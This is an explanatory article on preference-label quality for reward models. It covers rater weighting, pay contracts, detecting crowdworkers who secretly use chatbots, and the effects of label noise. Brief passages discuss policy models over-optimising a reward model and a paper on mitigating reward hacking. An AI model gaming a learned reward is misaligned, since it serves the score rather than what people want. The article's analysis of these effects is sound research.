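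Both versions assume that a rater is equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, which penalises raters who receive the hardest ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses this by modelling how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess.

### A version for comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each item has one right answer. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the idea to comparisons by adding a rater's accuracy to the Bradley-Terry formula. They called the result CrowdBT. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability for the first response and a is the rater's accuracy, then

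P(rater marks the first response) = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

For accuracies of at least 0.5, this is the same as the coin-flip model, with a = (1 + η)/2, so an effort rate of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.8. At an accuracy of 0.5, the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. Below 0.5, CrowdBT treats each label as a vote for the other response, which makes sense for a rater who has misunderstood the question and keeps choosing the worse response.

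CrowdBT alternates between fitting the objects' scores and the raters' accuracies. It normally starts by assuming every rater is perfect. Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated raters who compared 400 pairs of objects, with ten labels on each pair. When the raters were right 67% of the time on average, CrowdBT recovered 87% of the true ordering, compared with 80% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When they were right only a third of the time, CrowdBT recovered 11%, because its starting assumption led it to treat inaccurate raters as accurate. Starting instead from each rater's results on five gold pairs raised this to 90%.

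The gain was smaller with real people. In this test, 624 crowdworkers compared the reading difficulty of passages from 491 documents. At its best setting, CrowdBT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order. The ordinary model got 68.2% right, or 67.0% when the votes on each pair were first replaced with a majority label. Most of these crowdworkers were already fairly good, so the weights had less to correct.

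Chen and colleagues also used the estimates to choose which rater should judge which pair next. In a simulation where the software did not deliberately test raters, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the software sent many pairs to raters who judged them badly.

Raters are hard to weight when a developer buys only one label per pair. If each response also appears in only one pair, the votes alone can't distinguish a perfect rater from a guesser. To tell them apart, the vendor would need some overlapping work, gold items with known answers, or a reward model that can predict a rater's choices from other people's labels.

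### Why careful raters with unusual tastes lose weight

Both methods estimate accuracy from agreement, so raters who consistently hold a minority preference look inaccurate. Suppose half of the pairs contain a factual error in one response, and every rater chooses the other response. The remaining pairs each offer a long and a short answer. Four-fifths of the raters always choose the long one, and the rest always choose the short one.

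A rater who likes short answers will match the consensus on every factual pair and on none of the length pairs. Their estimated accuracy will be about 0.5, the same as a coin-flipper's, so both methods will ignore all their labels, including the correct ones on the factual pairs. If the length pairs made up 80% of the work, the estimate would fall to about 0.2, and their correct factual judgements would count as evidence for the wrong response.

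Giving the minority almost no weight also exaggerates the majority's preference. Weighted support for the long answer rises from 80% to nearly 100%, so a reward model trained on these labels would learn that almost everyone wants more detail.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found a similar problem on fairly subjective tasks. It tested measures of agreement and two established methods for scoring raters from their labels, MACE and CrowdTruth. Most careless raters had label distributions similar to those of good raters, and the ones who could reliably be identified tended to follow a fixed pattern. Careless raters were often less random than the others, which also adds to the doubts about the coin-flip model and means that filters could remove people with minority opinions instead.

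The simplest protection is to estimate a rater's accuracy only from gold items with nearly certain answers, then weight all of the rater's work by that estimate. The rater who prefers short answers would keep full weight. A vendor using CrowdBT can also prevent a rater's estimated accuracy from falling below 0.5 unless gold items confirm that the rater is choosing the worse response.

Before removing anyone, the vendor should compare several measures.

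| Gold items | Hidden duplicates | Agreement with others | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Frequent guessing | Warn, retest, then remove |
| Low on one subject | High | Low on that subject | Misreading or lack of knowledge | Retrain or reassign |
| High | Low | Low | Recognises the gold items | Expert audit |
| High | High | Low on debatable pairs | Unusual taste | Keep |

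The last row is safe only if the gold items are balanced for length and other obvious features, as described earlier.

The vendor can also compare the labels before and after filtering. If the share of votes for short answers falls from 20% to 5%, the filter has probably removed real preferences for short answers along with the mistakes. With enough labels, a developer could fit separate scores for groups of raters who choose alike, then weight each group by its share of the people the developer wants the model to serve. The developer has to decide those shares, since they can't be derived from estimates of rater accuracy.

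### Bonuses and pay that rises with quality

A vendor can also pay raters for being careful. In their paper on self-consistency, Liu and colleagues compare two contracts. One offers a base salary and a fixed bonus for passing a quality test. The other, a linear contract, pays more for each check the rater passes.

The company's payoff falls short of what it could achieve if it could see each rater's effort directly. As the number of checked items n grows, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Raising n from 100 to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and 25% with linear pay. These rates leave out constant factors, so we can't tell from them which contract is better for a rater with only 20 checks.

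Linear pay does better than an all-or-nothing bonus because a rater's score depends partly on luck, and people who dislike risk want extra money to accept an uncertain income. One unlucky answer near the pass mark can cost a rater the whole bonus, but only a small amount under linear pay.

Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate if raters can choose any level of effort and the following assumptions hold:

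- Raters dislike risk, and each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before.
- More care takes more effort, and each further increase is at least as hard as the last.
- Better labels help the company, but each improvement helps no more than the previous one.
- Pay has upper and lower limits, which are far enough apart to compensate for any level of effort.
- The ideal effort rate is above 0 and below 1.
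- The checked items are independent, and the chance of passing changes smoothly with effort.

The company must also know enough about raters' preferences to predict how they will respond to a contract. The result changes if raters can choose between only a few levels of effort. The bonus is then the better contract, and its shortfall shrinks exponentially as the number of checks grows. The result also changes if raters don't mind risk at all, because linear pay can then reach the ideal with any number of checks.

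Payments also have to be large enough to make extra care worthwhile. Suppose a rater would want an extra $10 a week to raise their effort rate from 0.8 to 0.9. If careful people never change their minds, this raises expected self-consistency by only five percentage points. Pay that is linear in self-consistency would therefore have to rise by about $2 a week for each point.

Liu and colleagues checked these rates with simulated raters, so the results don't show how people would respond. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect. But the assumption about risk is plausible for many data workers. Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, so losing a bonus because of one unlucky answer could hurt them badly.

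The vendor also has to choose carefully which measure to base pay on. Paying raters for agreeing with each other would give someone who prefers the short answer a reason to mark the long one if they expect most others to prefer it.

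## Can the checks catch raters who use chatbots?

Raters whose income depends on giving consistent, popular answers can get them from a chatbot in seconds. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. He spoke to three people on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One said they saw colleagues using AI "all the time" and that vendors had caught many. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

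Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Such use is difficult to confirm because most of the usual controls test for guessing or inconsistency, and a rater who uses a chatbot may show neither.

### Why the usual checks miss them

A chatbot is likely to get gold items right, since the correct answers to those items are nearly certain. It will also usually pick the same response when shown the same pair twice, so a rater who may have read nothing would have an estimated effort rate close to 1 on hidden duplicates. Two raters who use the same chatbot will agree more often than two careful people do.

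Suppose that on every pair, 80% of careful raters prefer the same response, and a chatbot always picks that response. The table shows what happens as more raters copy the chatbot's answers while the rest stay careful.

| Share of raters copying the chatbot | Agreement between raters | Kappa | Votes for the popular response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0.36 | 80% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.41 | 82% |
| 30% | 76% | 0.52 | 86% |
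| 60% | 85% | 0.71 | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Copying distorts what a reward model learns, even though a supervisor would probably welcome these agreement figures. With 30% of raters copying the chatbot, the learned score gap rises from about 1.4 to 1.8, and the increase comes from the chatbot. The damage is worse on pairs where the chatbot picks the less popular response, perhaps because it favours length. On those pairs, the votes are evenly split once 37.5% of raters copy the chatbot, even though four-fifths of careful people still prefer the other response.

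Dawid and Skene's method can worsen the problem of raters using chatbots, because a large group of raters copying one chatbot can look more accurate than careful raters and receive more weight.

In 2023, a Kenyan annotator told Josh Dzieza that he ran several accounts and got high marks for quality thanks to ChatGPT. When they spoke, the annotator was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's responses on seven criteria. Dzieza reported this in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, which DSHR's Blog quotes in *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026).

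By contrast, ordinary gold items would probably catch another contractor Cox interviewed, who had worked for various AI companies and chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

### How common is it?

In a June 2026 New Scientist article, *People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it*, Matthew Sparkes described the practice as seemingly widespread, based on accounts from several whistleblowers. These show that some raters use chatbots, but accounts from people who contact a journalist can't establish what share of raters do.

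HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises three of the accounts. A worker under the name Alice said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI and tried to catch people who broke them, but she didn't think they could stop it. She blamed low pay and projects that end without warning. Bob broke the rules before his employer promoted him to a job that included catching others. Carol was terrified of losing her income, so she started having a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, and gradually used it for much more.

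The best-known early measurement is *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, who asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise extracts from medical papers. Using a detector trained for the purpose, they estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. Workers have an obvious reason to use a chatbot for summaries, which take several minutes to write. A preference label takes one click, so a chatbot would save them only reading time. The estimate may therefore be a poor guide to preference work, and it is also dated and based on a small sample.

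Recent survey research gives much lower figures. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. The researchers used an automated check for AI agents, which are programs that can fill in a survey by themselves. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples and about 16% of 400 responses in the other, from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The researchers suspect that old-fashioned scripts, rather than chatbots, produced the flagged Mechanical Turk responses. Those answers were poor, whereas three chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality.

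Prolific funded the study, built the detector and employs two of the study's authors. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has since cited the result in an open letter. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders couldn't verify the claims because the firm hadn't given them access to its detector. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data integrity and was not involved in the study, called the analysis rigorous.

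In a pilot, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This doesn't show how many other AI systems would escape detection. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings.

A larger problem for preference annotation is that the study looked for agents, which WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* distinguishes from people who use a chatbot as an assistant. If a rater photographs the screen with a phone, asks a chatbot which response is better and clicks the answer, most software would see normal human activity because a person is clicking. None of these figures therefore measures how often raters use chatbots to choose preference labels, and the true rate could be well above 1% on some projects.

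### Traces in timing, typing and writing

The simplest check is how quickly a rater submits a label. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 100 seconds to read the two answers about necklaces in MultiPref, so a label after 15 seconds suggests that the rater didn't read both. But a fast label doesn't show whether the rater used a chatbot or just skimmed. A chatbot user can also wait before submitting, and loses no time if they do other work meanwhile.

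Keystroke records can show whether a person typed an answer or pasted it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that uses these records to detect AI-assisted cheating.

The researchers embedded this method in three studies with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. A preference label involves no typing, so a vendor could use the method only by also asking raters for a written reason. Even then, a rater can retype the chatbot's text, and an honest rater may paste in a reason drafted in another program.

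Some vendors monitor raters' screens. According to passages of the New Scientist article quoted in a forum thread that the user Infrapink started, Outlier used a program called Hubstaff to take screenshots at random moments. Bob, who worked for Outlier, found chatbots open in other tabs or minimised, and desktop folders whose names revealed that raters used chatbots. Screenshots can't show a chatbot on a second device.

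Reviewers can also check raters' written reasons for signs of chatbot use. Cox found that reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools such as GPTZero as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern, not a single clue. But Alice says that raters can easily tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs, and that only the most careless get caught. If she is right, reviewers can't infer much about how other raters write from the ones they catch.

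A vendor can learn more from raters' written reasons by asking about them later, for example in a calibration session. This takes a supervisor's time. Even honest raters forget their reasons, so the questions should be about recent work.

### Items that chatbots get wrong

Survey researchers sometimes ask questions that a chatbot can answer easily but most people can't, and treat a correct answer as suspicious. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* calls these "reverse shibboleth" items and lists them among the methods Prolific tested, along with mouse tracking and cognitive traps. However, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks, including reverse shibboleths (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*).

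For preference annotation, the closer equivalent is a gold item on which chatbots choose the wrong response. The vendor runs several current models on a batch, finds pairs where they make the same mistake, and keeps those where independent experts agree that the models are wrong. Suppose careful raters get 90% of these items right and a chatbot gets 20%. If the vendor flags anyone with five or fewer correct out of ten, it will catch 99% of raters who always copy the chatbot and flag 0.2% of careful ones. It will catch only about half of those who copy it on half their work.

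The arithmetic is encouraging, but good items are hard to find. A pair that fools a chatbot through confident tone or length may fool people too, so a low score could come from an honest rater who lacks expertise. Items also go out of date when a new model stops making the mistake. The vendor doesn't know which model its raters use, so it would have to test the items regularly on current chatbots and drop any that they now get right.

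### Agreement that a chatbot can't explain

Another approach is to look for information in a rater's labels that the vendor could not have got from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on peer prediction, which scores people without an answer key, by how their answers relate to other people's.

The vendor first has a chatbot label the pairs, then groups them by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, it counts how often a rater and a colleague match on the same pair. It then compares the rater's answer on one pair with the colleague's answer on a different pair from the same group. For a choice between two responses, the score is

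matches on the same pair − matches across different pairs

averaged over the groups. Two people who simply follow the chatbot will match just as often across different pairs, because the chatbot gave the same answer to all of them.

For example, take the pairs on which the chatbot chose the first response. Suppose 90% of careful raters agree with it on three-quarters of these pairs, but only 10% do on the rest. A rater who uses the same chatbot gets the first response as its answer 95% of the time, and the exceptions are spread randomly across the pairs.

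| Who is compared | Matches on the same pair | Matches across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 82% | 58% | 0.24 |
| Two chatbot users | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| One careful rater and one chatbot user | 68% | 68% | 0 |

Raters who use chatbots rank first by ordinary agreement but last by the new score. Careful raters get their score from the pairs where they notice something the chatbot missed.

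When Zhang and colleagues ran a real chatbot several times, its answers were still related to one another and to people's answers after this adjustment, perhaps because it is uncertain about the same pairs each time. But the link between two people's answers was generally stronger, provided the vendor used the same model as the cheating raters. That difference is enough for the method to work on raters who copy the chatbot or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest, but not on raters who work out their own answer and then blend it with the chatbot's. The researchers say that catching this second group may require many checks against known answers.

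They tested the method on 10,461 preference pairs, each labeled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The last column shows the AUC that each method fell below in the worst tenth of trials.

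| Method | Average AUC | Worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement corrected for chance matches | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Counting only agreements that differ from the chatbot | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Peer prediction adjusted for the chatbot's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The established methods did well when few raters copied GPT-4 and got worse as the number rose. At their worst, they tended to rank the copiers above the raters who did their own work. The new method was steadier, and it usually beat the version without the adjustment even when the chatbot labeled only half of the pairs.

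These results are promising but come from favourable conditions. The cheats were simulated and copied every answer, and GPT-4 generated both their answers and the vendor's labels. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one that predicts people's choices better would leave less for careful raters to add. The method also needs at least two raters on each pair, but many developers buy only one label per pair.

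### Honest raters under suspicion

Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few may have been cheating, while others may have received many difficult pairs. When careful people would split evenly on a pair, two honest raters have an expected score of zero. An honest rater whose tastes match the chatbot's would also score badly.

A vendor that relied only on a check with an AUC of 0.85 would falsely accuse many raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters cheat, and the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread. A threshold that flags 5% of honest raters would catch about 43 cheaters and accuse 45 honest people.

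Clues in a rater's writing carry a different risk, because they can flag people for how they use English. For example, a less fluent rater may use translation software, which can produce the same polished phrasing as a chatbot.

Contractors on the OpenAI projects post suspicious examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But the people answering may never find out whether they were right, so their confidence doesn't show that they are accurate. Reviewers are also instructed not to tell raters why they suspect AI, since this would help cheats avoid detection. As a result, an honest rater who appeals has no specific evidence to dispute.

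A vendor can deal with this by following up every score or clue with a further test. It could ask the rater to judge a few dozen new pairs on a supervised call and explain some of the choices aloud. If the rater now disagrees with the chatbot much more often than before on similar pairs, the suspicion is stronger. If the rate of disagreement stays the same, the rater's own judgments are probably just similar to the chatbot's. The vendor should allow for nerves, and for raters who write English better than they speak it.

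### Banned use and permitted help

Raters need to know what counts as cheating. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation for their feedback. At Outlier, by contrast, Bob said management wavered between light tolerance and an outright ban. A rater could have broken a rule that a manager had not enforced the week before.

The effect on the data depends on whether the rater still makes the choice. A translation tool or a search engine can help a rater understand a response or check a fact, and tool-assisted labelling improved a reward model in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project. A chatbot that names the better response replaces the rater's judgement. Carol's use began between these two cases, since a chatbot that checks a label against the guidelines may also persuade the rater to change it.

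Undeclared chatbot use also leaves the developer unable to tell which of the labels it paid for contain human judgement. The developer may then use those labels to check the same AI judges that produced them. If it got AI labels directly, it could test them and mix them with human labels in known proportions.

Some coverage warns of "model collapse", in which models deteriorate after training on AI-generated material. HuffPost Greece reports that Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist this is the worst case and probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data prevents it. This is somewhat reassuring about generated text, but a reward model can learn a chatbot's preferences without collapsing.

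A vendor that permits chatbot assistance can build the tool into the labelling page and log its use. Raters should choose a response before seeing the tool's answer, because seeing it first can anchor their judgment, as it does for reviewers. If a rater then changes the label, the vendor can keep both answers and measure how often the tool changed the result.

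## How much does label noise harm a reward model?

Some careless labels will get past any set of checks. How much a developer should pay to remove them depends on the damage they do, which is modest for some kinds of error and severe for others.

### What a random flip costs

Suppose chance reverses a share ε of all labels, regardless of the pair or the rater. If careful raters prefer the first response with probability p, the share of recorded labels that favour it is

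(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If the better response wins 80% of comparisons without label noise (p = 0.8), randomly flipping 20% of the labels (ε = 0.2) reduces its win rate to 68%. Its margin above 50% shrinks from 30 points to 18.

This is the coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues in different notation. A coin flip differs from the careful choice half the time, so a rater who guesses on 40% of items reverses 20% of labels. In general, η = 1 − 2ε.

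Label noise shrinks the lead but leaves the scatter of the votes about the same, so the number of labels needed to detect the lead grows with the inverse square of its size. On close pairs, a noisy label therefore contains about (1 − 2ε)² as much information about the score gap as a clean one.

| Share flipped (ε) | Effort rate (η) | Votes for the better response when p = 0.8 | Information per label on close pairs | Labels that equal one clean label |
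|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 77% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 74% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 62% | 16% | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 56% | 4% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

Label noise removes more information from clear pairs than from close ones. When a fifth of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), a label keeps about 26% of its information if p is 0.8, but only 10% if p is 0.95. At that flip rate, no response can expect more than 80% of the votes, so the reward model can't learn a reward gap wider than about 1.4, however strong the true preference is.

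By the same arithmetic, cutting random errors from 20% to 10% is worth as much as buying 78% more labels, and cutting them from 10% to 5% is worth as much as buying 27% more labels. A quality control step that halves a 20% error rate but doubles the cost of each label would therefore do slightly worse than spending the same money on more labels.

### A second opinion or a new pair?

A vendor with three labels to spend can put them all on one pair and take the majority, or put one on each of three pairs. Suppose careful raters would agree on every pair, the reward model can't yet predict their answer, and each rater independently gets it wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if two or three raters err:

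3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Taking the majority of three labels on the same pair lowers the error rate to about 10%, but three single labels on new pairs provide more information. The majority label contains 63% as much information as a clean label, or 21% per label collected. The three single labels contain 108% in total, or 36% each.

Repeat labels can be used more efficiently, but not enough to change the result. Keeping the split of votes instead of only the winner raises the 63% to 66%. A vendor that asks for a third label only when two raters disagree needs an average of 2.32 labels per pair and gets 27% per label. Labeling new pairs also covers more prompts. These findings support OpenAI's usual practice in 2020 and 2022 of buying one label per comparison.

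At a 20% error rate, buying three votes per pair becomes better than buying single votes on more pairs once a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. If the vendor buys the third vote only to break ties, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times the cost of a label. Two chatbot responses cost very little, but a prompt from a specialist or an hour-long run by an AI agent may cost far more than the label. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) makes a similar argument about labelled data in general.

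Repeat labels are also worth buying for evaluation sets. If a share ε of the labels are wrong, a reward model that is right on a share a of test pairs will match a(1 − 2ε) + ε of the labels. With 20% errors, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. Adding more test pairs won't correct the scores or the gap. Using the majority of three labels per pair raises the better model's score to about 82%.

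Correlated errors can favour either labelling more pairs or adding a second rater. If one rater labels all the medical pairs and misunderstands the subject, having that rater label more will repeat the mistake, so a second rater is worth paying for. But if the second rater shares the misunderstanding, the extra label will only make the mistake look more credible.

### Errors that raters share

Random errors partly cancel out as labels accumulate. Shared errors don't, and a reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

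Suppose that in a fifth of pairs the longer response is clearly worse, but raters choose it 70% of the time. On the other pairs they make random errors 7.5% of the time. The overall error rate is still 20%, but most labels in the first group are wrong, so collecting ten times as many labels would make the reward model more likely to score the longer, worse response higher.

Taking the majority of three labels raises the error rate on the misleading pairs from 70% to 78%. On the other pairs, the error rate falls from 7.5% to under 2%. The overall rate therefore drops from 20% to 17%, and a supervisor who saw only that figure would think the data had improved.

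Training the language model then amplifies the damage, because the model writes more of whatever the reward model scores highly. This may explain the copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summaries, if raters rewarded copying because it was easy to check.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually measure the harm by flipping some labels in a dataset and training on the result. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated 13 raters by prompting language models in different ways, then flipped 25% of their labels to imitate human inconsistency. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 pairs.

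With these noisy labels, the model eventually over-optimised, meaning its reward scores kept rising while its answers became less popular. The same happened with labels from people, but not with those from a single GPT-4 rater, which was much more consistent.

People then compared some of the trained models with an older OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of comparisons. It won 43% after training on the noisy simulated labels and 50% after training on GPT-4's labels. The noisy labels also came from a more varied set of raters, so the flips may not account for the whole difference.

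Human labels gave the best result, 55%, although they were less consistent than GPT-4's. A single human label differed from the majority of three 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4 and 43% for the noisy simulated raters, so the planted flips had made the simulated raters less consistent than people. The human result shows that a noisier source can produce a better model if it reflects what the eventual judges want. Here, crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the results.

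Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge, corrupted its choices at error rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a much smaller language model on them with DPO. They then used the gold judge to compare the smaller model's answers before and after training.

Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which raising the error rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining lead and raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Later papers sometimes cite only the 30-point loss, which makes ordinary levels of noise seem more harmful than the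 experiment found.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of label noise matters more than the type. They compared uniform flips, errors that were more likely on close pairs, and errors from an imprecise score. All three types were random from one pair to the next, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors caused by habits that raters share.

### Damage that accuracy doesn't show

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped up to half of the labels in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models with 86 million and two billion parameters. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped.

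The average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses was much more sensitive to label noise than accuracy was. The gap halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random noise narrows the gap long before reversing it. A developer who tracks only accuracy could easily miss the change.

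The narrower gaps affected which responses were chosen. Wu used a language model to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response that each corrupted reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores when there were more responses to choose from. The model trained on unaltered labels used the same dataset, so the test measures disagreement with that model more than disagreement with human opinion.

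Random errors also made the smaller reward model rely more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Even random carelessness can therefore strengthen a bias already in the data.

Wu also tested which pairs are most vulnerable by swapping 30% of labels, chosen by score gap. The smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs when the swaps targeted the pairs with the narrowest gaps, compared with 23% when they targeted those with the widest. Wu takes this as a warning, since people are least sure about close pairs.

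The Bradley-Terry formula suggests the opposite for pairs on which people are evenly split, because the reversed label was almost as likely. One possible explanation is that a narrow gap in a reward model's scores doesn't mean people find the pair close. Reversing every label in a group is also a systematic error, unlike the scattered mistakes of a tired rater.

### How closely do planted errors resemble real ones?

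Uniform flips are still a standard way to simulate label noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses them to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". They approximate a rater who guesses on random items reasonably well, but they represent subjective judgement poorly because they reverse an obvious choice between a safe and a reckless answer as often as they reverse a choice between two poems.

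Real errors also cluster. A rater who skims tends to skim long responses, and one who misreads the instructions repeats the mistake across many comparisons. As described earlier, careless raters often follow a fixed pattern instead of choosing at random. Flipping labels uniformly at random therefore probably understates the harm these habits cause at the same error rate.

Experiments that add label noise start with data that already contains errors. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips a random 10% of all labels, the error rate rises to 26%. These experiments therefore measure the harm from adding noise, and are weaker evidence of the benefit of removing the original errors.

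Another of Wu's experiments shows how hard it can be to find errors by questioning raters. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. On four trials, the software then showed them the response they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the swaps. This weakens the case for using written reasons to verify labels, because people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable, since each person had already made a choice before the swap.

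### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, on five public datasets (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026).

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
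| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures can't be rates of random error. If 48% of the labels in SHP were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 52% of them, yet Gao and colleagues list a published result of about 74% for one reward model. The count for HH-RLHF, 321,600 samples, is exactly twice the number of training pairs that Wu gives, so Pan and colleagues seem to have assessed each response separately. A response assessed this way can look poor even if annotators were right to prefer it to a worse one.

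Gao and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were "noisy", meaning they differed from a reference such as an expert's choice. Honest differences alone could produce a figure in that range, since two careful people who each prefer response A with probability p = 0.8 will disagree 32% of the time.

*RLTHF* (2025), which proposes sending only the hardest pairs to people, tried correcting the data by reversing every label that differed from a model's judgment. These made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. Language models trained on the revised data improved more than those trained on the original data. The researchers infer that the reversals fixed more errors than they introduced. That is plausible, but the result could also reflect similar preferences in the judge that evaluated the language models and the model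 that chose the reversals.

Some of the worst errors come from bugs rather than raters. Wu reports that fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data, months after its release.

### Training methods that allow for noise

If the developer knows the error rate, it can adjust the training formula. A standard loss is a penalty that grows as the model's scores contradict the label. Let L be the DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. The robust version of DPO that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes uses

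((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the adjusted loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, it equals the loss from clean labels. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The guide says that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

The adjustment corrects the average but can't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2. The adjustment also assumes the same error rate for every pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate ε for each pair from features such as the lengths of the responses. They tested this by deliberately introducing flips that depended on features of the pair.

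For a one-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the accuracy of ordinary DPO fell from 61.8% with 10% of labels flipped to 51.9% with 40% flipped. Robust DPO was more accurate at 10% (65.9%) but less accurate at 40% (47.7%). A uniform correction can therefore lower accuracy when the errors follow a pattern.

The pair-by-pair method's accuracy rose from 67.2% at a 10% flip rate to 70.8% at 40%, which suggests that the planted pattern was unusually easy to recognise. The correction also had the same mathematical form as the program that made the flips. Despite its large gains on planted errors, the method did not produce better answers on the original labels, which contained only naturally occurring errors. It raised accuracy there from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

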